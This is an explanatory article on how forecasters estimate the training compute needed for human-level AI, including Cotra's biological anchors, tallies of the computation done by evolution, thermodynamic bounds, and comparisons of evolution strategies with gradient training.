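# Compute estimates for human-level AI and the training routes they assume

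## What an estimate of required compute prices

Since the 1980s, forecasters have tried to work out how much computation it would take to build a machine with human-level abilities. They had no direct way to measure this, so they started by counting or estimating the connections in a brain, the animals that lived during evolution, or the computation used by the AI systems of their day. Their answers differ enormously. Some of the difference reflects ignorance about brains and machine learning, but a good deal of it arises because the forecasters assumed different ways of building the machine. For example, repeating evolution on a computer would take a different amount of computation from teaching a ready-made infant mind.

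The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), estimated how fast the whole brain computes by scaling up from the retina, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of calculation in later books. Both then asked when a computer of that speed would become cheap. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to produce a brain-sized program rather than to run one. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), used six biological hypotheses, which she called anchors, to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report became the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. Her colleague Tom Davidson used a training requirement of this kind in a 2023 model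 of how quickly AI would go from doing some cognitive work to doing all of it. The research group Epoch AI published a summary of Cotra's method and later, in 2023, its own estimate, which starts from the performance of language models instead of from biology.

### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a machine's speed. A machine that sustains 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) does about 8.6e19 FLOP in a day.

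Training compute is the total FLOP that go into the training run that produces a model. Inference compute is what the model consumes afterwards, each time somebody uses it. For a language model both depend on the number of parameters N, the adjustable values inside the network, and training also depends on the number of tokens D, the word fragments it learns from. A common rule of thumb is

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

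with two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, so its training took roughly 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or 3e23 FLOP. The machine in the previous paragraph would need ten years for that, and a thousand such machines would need under four days. Running GPT-3 costs only the two operations per parameter, about 3.5e11 FLOP per token, so users would have to put some 900 billion tokens through it before inference caught up with training.

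Later runs were larger, though by less than one might guess. Epoch AI estimates that Google's PaLM (2022) used about 2.5e24 FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3 and nearly one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) more. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 1e26 FLOP each, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes the later training stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A commenter on the same page, Vladimir Nesov, considers it possible that the larger Claude Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP. Even so, many of the leading models of 2026 used at most about 300 times the compute of GPT-3, and they can do vastly more.

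Extrapolating from such runs requires a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the error of language models falls as a power law in each of the three. Their exponent for size was about 0.076, so ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16 percent (10 to the power −0.076 is 0.84), provided that nothing else limits the model. The error is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It does not measure what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards to solve problems and follow instructions. A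 scaling law therefore applies to a given way of training. It can estimate the compute needed to reach a lower error by that method, but someone still has to decide which error corresponds to which ability.

### The cheapest route

The compute needed to reach a given capability depends on the training methods used. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 to train small models, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 1e19 FLOP, the better data of 2025 reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. A 2019 estimate of the compute needed for a given score would therefore have assumed the methods of 2019.

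Routes differ by far more than that. A route, here, is a specific method of getting to a capability, with its search procedure, learning algorithm, data and training target. Cotra's six anchors amount to six routes towards one goal, and their median prices run from about 1e28 to about 1e41 FLOP in Epoch AI's summary. The natural way to define the true requirement for a capability K in year t is as the price of the cheapest route that exists:

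$$C^*(K,t) = \min_{r \,\in\, R(K,t)} C(r)$$

R(K,t) is the set of all routes that people could follow in year t and that would end in K, and C(r) is everything that route r costs in FLOP. Nobody can evaluate this minimum, because nobody has the full list of routes. But a minimum can never exceed any single member of the set, so a forecaster who prices one route at P has shown that C* ≤ P, on three conditions:

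- The route would work. If no budget would make it succeed, it is not in R, and its price bounds nothing.
- P includes all the costs. If the forecaster has left some out, C(r) may be higher than P, and so may C*.
- The target of the route is at least as demanding as K, so that whoever reached it would have K as well.

If all three hold, the upper bound holds too, even if the route is a poor choice. A lower bound can't be established in the same way, because it requires ruling out every route that uses less compute, including those nobody has thought of. Careful work on one route doesn't help rule out the others.

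### Where the price comes out too high

Most of the routes in this literature are unoptimized, meaning they leave out savings that engineers know of or could expect to find. The search procedure is one source of waste. Natural selection found the human brain by trying variants over hundreds of millions of years, and a forecaster who adds up the computation in all those animals is estimating the compute for a search that no engineer would run. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, regards that total as very conservative, because machine learning improves a system much faster than natural selection does.

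Ordinary training can be wasteful in the same way. Suppose developers trained a network ten times the size of a human brain by trial and error on tasks where each try takes days, weeks or months of thought. Karnofsky estimates that this would cost about a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. He uses essay writing to show how training could be less wasteful. A model can practise adding one good next sentence a million times, then write whole essays by repeating that short task, instead of attempting a million full essays. Whether the hardest human tasks can be broken up like this is one of the big open questions in Cotra's calculation, and the million-trillion-dollar figure assumes they can't.

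An estimate also depends on the date of the methods it assumes. Cotra estimated the compute needed with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and treated later improvements as a separate term when she considered affordability. Her 2020 figure therefore has to be adjusted for those improvements before it can be used for 2026.

Cotra's estimate also depends on its target, which she pictured as a "virtual human", a model that could do what a remote worker does about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. When Filan (2021) interviewed her for *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said this target was sufficient but not quite necessary to transform the economy, and that she had allowed about one order of magnitude for the difference. Several narrower systems might together transform the economy, in which case that allowance would be too small.

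These overestimates multiply. If an estimate assumes a search that uses 100 times too much compute, methods 100 times less efficient than current ones, and a target 10 times too large, it will be 100,000 times too high, even though no single assumption looks outlandish.

### Costs taken as free

The opposite error is to leave out something that takes a lot of compute. Cotra criticizes older forecasters, with whom she associates Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, for this error. They compared the speed of a computer with the speed of a brain and expected human-level AI once a computer as fast as a brain was cheap. But a computer fast enough to run a mind is of little use without the right program, and they left out the compute needed to find that program.

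Her own lifetime anchor makes a milder form of the same assumption. It adds up what one brain computes between birth and adulthood, which is the right price for someone who already possesses the infant's learning algorithm. Evolution paid for that algorithm, and an engineer who lacks it has to pay for it in some other way. (Cotra gave this anchor little weight, for a related reason: the models of her day always needed more practice at a task than people do.)

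The estimate leaves out more than computation. Karnofsky lists hiring researchers, running experiments and, perhaps hardest, setting up a task so that a model can try it an enormous number of times. If good training environments for scientific research turn out to be nearly impossible to build, the big training run fails no matter how much is spent on it, and the route drops out of R.

An estimate that leaves out a requirement is not an upper bound on the compute needed, nor is it a lower bound, because the training route it assumes may waste compute elsewhere. Cotra's calculation for a brain-sized network plausibly overestimates by including brute-force practice that engineers would avoid, and underestimates by counting the environments at zero. The total doesn't show which error is larger.

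### The last run and the search before it

The compute needed to find a method should be counted separately from the compute needed to use it. When Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model, the final run follows many smaller ones that tested ideas, most of which presumably failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the checks before one large run now use as much compute as training an entire model took 18 months earlier (华尔街见闻, *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though single runs are modest in size, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

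If a chip does 4e14 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour, a final training run of 1e26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, so research doesn't explain the whole gap, but a final run of this size is clearly a small part of the company's spending.

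The search also doesn't require a fixed number of FLOP, because labour and compute can partly substitute for each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under that model, a laboratory that lost half its research compute could maintain its rate of progress with about 76 percent more labour. The exponents are a modelling choice, but some substitution seems hard to deny.

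The relevant compute estimate depends on the developer. The first to reach a capability needs compute for both the search for a method and the final training run, while a rival with the finished recipe needs only enough for the run. Estimates that include the search are therefore hard to compare with those that don't. The evolution total is almost entirely search. Cotra's neural network anchors, with medians between about 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP, cover one final run and assume that the method already exists.

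### A bound and a guess

An upper bound on required compute is a number that the requirement does not exceed, while a central guess is one that the requirement is about equally likely to be above or below. A figure that works well as one of these can be a very poor choice for the other.

Suppose the task is to find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion names. Reading down from the top takes at most a billion comparisons. This method performs exactly the task and the count includes every step, so a billion is a valid upper bound. Now suppose that the largest affordable computer can do 1,000 comparisons and that this limit doubles every two years. The limit will reach a billion after 20 doublings, so it is correct to say that the task will be feasible within 40 years. But "in about 40 years" would be a terrible forecast, because the computer can already find the name by opening the list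 in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name and repeating. This takes at most 30 comparisons, about 33 million times fewer than the bound.

Repeated halving finds a name in about 30 comparisons only if the list is already sorted, and sorting a billion names takes around 30 billion comparisons. For a single name in an unsorted list, no method beats reading from the top, which takes a billion comparisons in the worst case. Reading down the list therefore gives the same bound of a billion whether or not the list is sorted, but that bound is far too high for a sorted list and exactly right for the worst case in an unsorted one. Turning a bound into a forecast requires independent evidence about how much better the other methods are.

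In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's report along these lines. He grants that the calculation "acts as if" developers will get to transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and he thinks they almost certainly will not. He values it for showing the date by which even very extravagant training runs would become affordable. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the report, gives the impression that it assumes modern machine learning methods will be the route to transformative AI.

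Cotra's figures are not a strict upper bound, though. She spread her probability over the six anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them are too low, so her estimate is a best guess about a particular route. Epoch AI's phrase for the big-model route, a "soft upper bound", seems about right as a description of how that estimate relates to the true requirement. It is an upper bound because other routes may need less compute, and soft because this route might fail or need more than Cotra estimated.

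## Adding up the computation done by evolution

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence. Several forecasters have therefore tried to total the computation that went on in animal nervous systems along the way, on the theory that a computer doing the same amount of work could get the same result. The sum has three inputs:

$$C_{\text{evo}} = n \times f \times T$$

Here n is the average number of neurons (nerve cells) alive at one time, f is the FLOP/s assigned to each neuron, and T is the duration in seconds. Other authors start from the energy that reaches the Earth instead of counting neurons. Most published totals lie between 1e40 and 1e51 FLOP, and most of that spread comes from differences in f.

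### Simulating every neuron

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a philosophy paper on what human evolution implies about the difficulty of AI, examines the argument that people will soon be able to produce human-level AI by running genetic algorithms. These programs generate variants of a design, test them and breed from the best. The argument assumes that evolution produced human intelligence without needing extraordinary luck, and that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat that much selection on a human timescale. Shulman and Bostrom add up evolution's computation to test the second assumption.

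The estimate leaves out most of the history of life and starts with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Roughly 5e30 bacteria and other simple cells are alive today, but the estimate excludes them because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. The computer scientist Eric Baum would start earlier, because he thinks the way genomes came to be organized made later evolution search more effectively. The estimate counts neurons instead of animals because testing the variants typically takes the most computation in a genetic algorithm, and a test of intelligence plausibly means simulating a brain while it develops, learns and thinks.

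About 1e19 insects are alive at any time. Shulman and Bostrom assume each has 1e5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 1e24. This assumption is deliberately generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They then multiply by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. Humans add little to this total, since before agriculture they had fewer than 1e18 neurons between them.

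The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. The table applies the per-neuron figures that Shulman and Bostrom list to 1e25 neurons over a billion years (3.15e16 seconds).

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in one year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 FLOP/s | 3e41 to 3e42 FLOP |
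| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 1e37 FLOP/s | 3e44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin–Huxley (realistic electrical behaviour) | 1.2 million | 1e40 FLOP/s | 4e47 FLOP |
| Multicompartmental (many parts per neuron) | 1.2e9 to 1.2e10 | 1e43 to 1e44 FLOP/s | 4e50 to 4e51 FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a one-year run would need 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. Only the upper end follows from their inputs. Even at 1 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating 1e25 neurons a billion times faster than real time takes 1e34 FLOP/s. To get 1e31, simulating each neuron would have to take only 0.001 FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes. One guess is that they subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice.

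The correction helps their argument that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards faster chips, would not close the gap. At their rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century would take the fastest supercomputer of the time from 1e16 to 1e31 FLOP/s. That just about reaches the published lower end, but it is a thousand times below the corrected one.

Multiplying the published range of speeds by the 3.15e7 seconds in a year gives a total of about 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP, or about 3e41 to 4e51 FLOP with the corrected lower end. The one-year deadline doesn't affect the total, because a ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed.

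The neuron count is probably too high, as intended. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* estimates each major animal group separately and reaches a total of 1e23 to 1e24 neurons in animals alive today, with small land arthropods, fish and nematodes (roundworms, mostly tiny) contributing roughly equal shares. It starts from the same 1e19 arthropods, but only 1 to 5 percent of these are about the size of a fruit fly or larger. Most are springtails and mites, and a springtail has perhaps 5,800 neurons.

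The blog estimates a total of 1e32 to 7e32 neuron-years over the whole of history, where a neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. The lower figure is based on the assumption that neurons reached their present abundance when insects evolved, 470 million years ago. The higher one is based on the assumption that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give 1e34 neuron-years, which is 15 to 100 times as many. This difference is small compared with the ten orders of magnitude between the least and most compute-intensive neuron models.

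### Cotra's worms

The evolution anchor in Cotra's 2020 report is a simpler sum. She assumes that 1e21 animals were alive at any given time, each computing about as much as a nematode:

$$10^{21} \text{ animals} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{16} \text{ s} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

The duration is the least controversial part. Cotra dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years (1.9e16 seconds) ago and rounds down. She also calls the period "~1 billion years" (3e16 seconds), but a factor of three hardly matters here.

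Cotra's population figure is the middle of the range given in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, 1e20 to 1e22 nematodes. A soil survey supports her choice. *Nematodes uncovered* combines 6,759 samples from every continent with maps of climate, soil and vegetation, and estimates that the world's topsoil holds 4.4e20 nematodes. That estimate doesn't include nematodes on the sea floor.

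The 1e4 FLOP/s figure is much looser. The laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so Cotra allows roughly one FLOP per synapse per second. The worm has 302 neurons, so this is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, which falls between the abstract models and the very simple neuron on Shulman and Bostrom's list.

Cotra used worms because she concluded that the average ancestor was tiny. She compared nematodes, which together perform about 1e25 FLOP/s, with seven billion humans, who together perform about 7e24 FLOP/s at 1e15 each. The human total is nearly as large, but for most of evolutionary history there were few humans or none.

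This comparison leaves out the animals between worms and humans. The estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for a human brain is about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, 300 times the figure for a worm's neuron. If the figure for fish and insects is 1,000, then by Eukaryote Writes Blog's counts, fish would contribute 4e25 to 1.4e26 FLOP/s and land arthropods about the same amount, raising Cotra's total by a factor of between 10 and 35. The 1,000 is a guess, but the result shows that her 1e41 is not an especially cautious estimate of the computation animal brains did. Cotra doesn't present it as cautious. She calls her inputs rough best guesses that she had not investigated very thoroughly, and in her model 1e41 is the middle of a distribution many orders of magnitude wide.

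### Why Cotra left the figure alone

To estimate training compute from the computation done by evolution, Cotra assumes for this anchor that human-designed architectures and training algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection. More specifically, the assumption is that they do very little to reduce the computation needed for meta-learning (training a system to become good at learning), compared with simulating natural selection from something as primitive as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. The anchor makes no assumption about the size of the model. Developers might use the 1e41 FLOP to train a network much larger than a human brain, a smaller one with far more data, or one that grows during training as animal brains did.

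Cotra doubted that engineers would do so badly. She thought there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution, such as smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She had also been willing to adjust another anchor, moving the one based on a human lifetime up by about three orders of magnitude. But she left the evolution anchor centred on 1e41, for several reasons:

- She wanted to keep the report simple, and had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.
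- She might have undercounted. The precursors of true neurons may matter, and for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA could cost more than simulating the nervous system. Leaving out the savings was "an easy fudge" to make up for this.
- Her most expensive neural network anchor, with a median of about 1e38 FLOP, was already close. Moving evolution down by several orders of magnitude would have put it below that anchor. She found this odd, because the evolution hypothesis is meant for people who expect current training methods to do worse than the neural network anchors assume.
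- She expected some machine learning researchers to argue that the requirement is substantially larger than everything animal brains ever computed. She disagreed, but thought the hypothesis should leave room for that view.

Only the possible undercount is a reason to think that evolution did more computation than the calculated total, and Cotra did not quantify it. The comparison with the neural network anchor keeps the hypotheses in a sensible order. That is reasonable when building a range of scenarios, but it makes the centre of this anchor depend partly on where another anchor was placed. The 1e41 figure is best read as a rough total of the computation done by animal nervous systems, which Cotra used without adjustment as a training requirement.

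### Starting from sunlight

The forecaster Ege Erdil tried to avoid counting animals altogether. Whatever evolution computed, it ran on the energy available on Earth, and physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can pay for. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

$$E = k\,T \ln 2$$

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is here the temperature in kelvin. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil estimates that the energy the Earth radiates could pay for about 1e47 bit erasures a year. He then reduces this by many orders of magnitude and settles on 1e45 FLOP for the whole of evolution, as a number big enough to be safe.

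Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review written during a 2023 mentorship programme, set out his steps. The Earth's energy budget is about 4e24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, a bit erasure costs 3e-23 joules, and dividing one by the other gives the 1e47. Erdil then applies four reductions:

- 2 orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3
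- 2 to 3 orders because one FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- 4 to 5 orders because real physical systems don't operate at the Landauer limit
- 2 to 3 orders because most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution

Erdil's reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. He uses 11, which leaves 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range would give a billion-year total between 1e43 and 1e46 FLOP.

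Only the temperature correction is straightforward physics. With that correction alone, sunlight could have powered about 1e54 bit erasures in a billion years. The further reduction of nine orders of magnitude, to 1e45, rests on judgement. A commenter on Erdil's post disputes one of these judgements, arguing that brains are not far from the physical limits because a single synaptic operation consists of very many elementary steps and a brain must also use energy for its wiring. If so, the reduction for inefficiency should be smaller but the reduction for erasures per FLOP should be larger, so the total may not change much.

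The human brain offers a rough check on those two reductions together. It runs on about 20 watts, and dividing that by kT ln 2, a calculation discussed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), gives a maximum of about 7e21 bit erasures a second. If the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, that is at most 7 million erasures per FLOP, which is within Erdil's combined allowance of 1 million to 100 million.

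To get a tighter limit, Ahuja and Schmidt reason that humans get more computation from a joule of energy than the Earth gets from an average joule of sunlight, since about half of sunlight is reflected or absorbed by the atmosphere before it reaches the ground. They therefore treat all the energy the Earth absorbed over a billion years as if it had been used as efficiently as a human uses energy. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides this total by the energy needed for one FLOP, based on either the brain's power consumption or the calories a whole person eats. The upper bounds are 6e40 FLOP using the brain and 2e40 FLOP using the whole body.

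These results don't follow from the method as they describe it. A billion years at 4e24 joules a year is 4e33 joules. A brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP, so the total would be 2e47 FLOP, about three million times their figure. For a whole body, at around 100 watts, it would be about 4e46 FLOP. Their best guess for the brain version, 9e37 FLOP, is even further off. At the same efficiency, it corresponds to 1.7e24 joules, less than half a year's energy. Either the model includes a large reduction that the description leaves out, or it contains a mistake.

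A simpler reason to doubt Ahuja and Schmidt's ceiling of 2e40 FLOP is that it is lower than Cotra's estimate of 1e41, though they regard it as the more informative upper limit. Their ceiling is meant to cover all the computation that sunlight could power at the efficiency of a human brain, while Cotra counts only the nervous systems of animals, which live on a tiny part of that sunlight. At that efficiency, her 1e25 FLOP/s would take about 2e11 watts, roughly one part in 600,000 of the Earth's energy budget, so a correct ceiling should be far above her count. The corrected ceiling of 2e47 is two million times her count, so it provides very little evidence about whether her count is right. Ahuja and Schmidt warned that their post was a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, and they describe converting energy into FLOP as "very weird".

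### Which inputs move the answer

Estimates of the duration range from about 500 million to a billion years, a factor of two. Estimates of the number of neurons differ by a factor of a few hundred. Estimates of the FLOP/s per neuron range from 1 to 1.2e10 in Shulman and Bostrom's list alone. If Cotra had kept her assumptions about worms and the duration of 1e16 seconds but used Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, her estimate would have been about 4e45 FLOP instead of 1e41.

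Better measurements of neurons would only partly settle the value of f, because authors mean different things by it. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, counts about 1,000 operations a second for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, since it can fire about once a millisecond. Shulman and Bostrom use 1.2 million FLOP/s for the same kind of neuron, because a computer needs that much to reproduce its electrical behaviour. Rerunning evolution would require the computation needed for simulation, but nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour the simulation would have to reproduce.

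The estimate also depends on what counts as computation. Kurian argues that protein fibres inside cells can process information using light, at up to 1e13 operations a second. Counting this processing raises his total for life on Earth from about 1e40 to about 1e60 operations, because nearly all complex cells, including those of plants, have such fibres. An engineer presumably wouldn't need to reproduce what happens inside plant cells to build human-level AI.

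### Why agreement between the totals is weak support

Erdil says Cotra used a different method but reached a number that is "not very different" from his. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, which may count as close only because the inputs are so uncertain. His reductions could have put his estimate anywhere from 100 to 100,000 times above hers.

Kurian's estimate for animals matches Cotra's much more closely, but only because two differences between them nearly cancel. He starts from 2 billion tonnes of carbon in all animals, assumes that a hundredth of it is in brains and that each neuron contains a billionth of a gram, and arrives at about 1e25 operations a second. This is the same as Cotra's rate, although his inputs have nothing to do with worms. His figures imply 2e22 neurons at 1,000 operations a second each, while hers imply 3e23 neurons at 33. He has about 15 times fewer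 neurons, each doing 30 times as much.

The estimates aren't fully independent either. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, had commissioned the neuron count on Eukaryote Writes Blog, and the blog takes several of its animal numbers from the same writer as Cotra does. Erdil, Ahuja and Schmidt all knew her 1e41 figure when they made their own estimates. More important, several of the calculations rest on similar assumptions about how many FLOP neural activity is equivalent to. Cotra assumes about one FLOP per synapse per second for a worm, and the usual estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for a human brain works out to between one and ten per synapse. If the right number were a thousand times higher, Cotra's total and the sunlight figures that rely on the brain's efficiency would all rise by the same factor, and they would still agree with one another as well as they do now.

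## Whether evolution's total is an upper bound

Even if Cotra's figure of 1e41 FLOP is about right for the total computation done by animal nervous systems, it is an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level AI only if rerunning evolution on a computer with that budget would produce human-level intelligence. Evolution did produce human brains, but a rerun might fail because the count omits something the rerun would have to compute, or because evolution on Earth was extraordinarily lucky. Either would invalidate the bound. Waste in natural selection can't invalidate it, and if engineers can avoid enough of that waste, the savings might also make up for the omitted computation.

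### Computation that engineers could avoid

Evolution doesn't select specifically for intelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, cleverer animals often use more energy or mature more slowly, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits. Where most animals die young, a better ability to learn has little time to be useful. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune systems, which have to keep changing because parasites do. And a population can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, whereas an engineer would notice the problem and try a larger change.

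Population sizes are another source of waste, because they depend on how many animals a habitat can feed. Cotra thinks they were probably far too large for an efficient search. In nematode worms, for example, a copying error hits any given letter of DNA roughly once in a few hundred million births. If the world's 1e21 nematodes belonged to a million species of equal size, each species would have 1e15 members, and every possible one-letter error would occur about a million times per generation. Many of these errors are always fatal. An engineer could test each of those a few times and then exclude it, and could also use the effects of one mutation to predict those of similar ones.

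Fitness is also a noisy measure of ability, because a well-designed animal can still starve or get eaten. Suppose a better brain raises the average number of surviving offspring by 1 percent, and luck gives the number for each animal a standard deviation equal to that average. It then takes on the order of 10,000 lives to tell the better brain from the old one. A test with a standard deviation of a tenth of the average would take about 100 trials.

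Nobody has a good way to add these savings up. Shulman and Bostrom said that, for all they knew, the combined savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's 1e41 FLOP, those savings would leave 1e36, 1e31 or 1e16 FLOP. The 1e16 figure can't be right, since a human brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would do that much in ten seconds. A saving of 25 orders is conceivable only if evolution's total was much larger than 1e41 FLOP. With the most detailed neuron model on Shulman and Bostrom's list, for example, it would reduce 4e51 FLOP to 4e26. They doubted that the savings would be large enough to make an evolutionary search feasible.

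Cotra argues that engineers already do far better than evolution. Training DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP. She estimates that all our ancestors together performed about 3e24 FLOP per second, so the training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If engineers were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

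This comparison somewhat favors the engineers. AlphaStar plays one game, and its training began with imitating records of human players, whose brains evolution had already produced. Cotra's other examples, recognizing objects and controlling movement, are fairer because natural selection strongly favored both abilities. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain away entirely.

### Random variation against gradients

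Developers usually train neural networks with gradients. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the network's error to calculate, for every parameter at once, how a small change would affect that error. A training step, including this calculation, takes about as much compute as running the network three times. Natural selection has no such procedure and has to find good changes by trial.

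Researchers can measure part of this difference with evolution strategies, a family of methods that improve a network without gradients. The computer makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise to the parameters of each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original towards the noise that went with high scores:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

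Here θ is the list of parameters, F is the score, ε_i is the noise for copy i, σ sets the size of the noise, and α sets the size of the step. For small σ, the average step points along the gradient, but any single step is very noisy.

The amount of noise depends on the size of the network. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove a formula for changes small enough that the score responds roughly linearly. For a block of d parameters and N random directions, the squared error of the estimated gradient is about d/N times the squared length of the true one. A typical block in a language model with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, so the computer has to try about 17 million directions to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. If the disadvantage grew the same way for a whole network, it would reach about 14 orders of magnitude at the 3e14 parameters that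 Cotra expects a transformative model to have.

Early experiments found nothing like that. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compared evolution strategies with A3C, a gradient-based method of the time, for training networks to play 51 Atari games. Evolution strategies matched A3C's final performance on most games with 3 to 10 times as much data, but needed about a third of the computation per unit of data because they skip backpropagation. With roughly equal computation, they did better on 23 games and worse on 28. On six simulated robot tasks, they needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as much data as TRPO, another gradient-based method, to match TRPO's final performance.

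The gap is small partly because gradients are less useful when a network learns from rewards. Backpropagation can't pass through the game itself, so the gradient method also has to estimate which actions helped. Its noise grows with the number of actions in an episode, unlike that of evolution strategies. Salimans and colleagues also argue that the difficulty of the problem matters, not the raw number of parameters. Duplicating every input to a simple model doubles its parameters but doesn't make the problem harder.

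Evolution strategies gave more surprising results on language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used them to train seven pretrained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each step used only 30 noisy copies of the model. A model with 3 billion parameters went from 10 percent correct to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the best gradient-based run. Averaged over the seven models, evolution strategies added 36.4 percentage points, while the gradient-based methods PPO and GRPO added between 17.9 and 21.4. In most cases evolution strategies matched the gradient methods with less than 20 percent as many evaluations.

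Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies that an estimate from 30 copies should be almost all noise. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, show how it can work anyway. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, and after 300 steps evolution strategies scored between 1.5 and 5.2 percentage points higher than GRPO on each. When they trained the model on the tasks one after another, with 100 steps for each, evolution strategies moved its parameters about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. Most of the movement was a random walk in directions that made little difference to the task. But the drift lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, whereas with GRPO it rose slightly to 78.3.

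All of these language models had already learned most of what they knew through backpropagation. Training one from scratch is a closer parallel to evolution, and the number of copies matters much more there. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per step, all sharing a batch of 16 text samples. It reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a model of a different design trained with a basic gradient method. They conclude that training from scratch needs large populations.

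Their result shows that the method can work, but not that it is efficient. Each step took at least a million runs of the network, while backpropagation on 16 samples costs about as much as 48 runs. That is a difference of more than 20,000 times per step. Since the two models had different designs, the errors also don't reveal how much of the result came from the search method. (One advantage of evolution strategies is that they can train this model at all: it uses only whole numbers, which ordinary backpropagation can't handle.)

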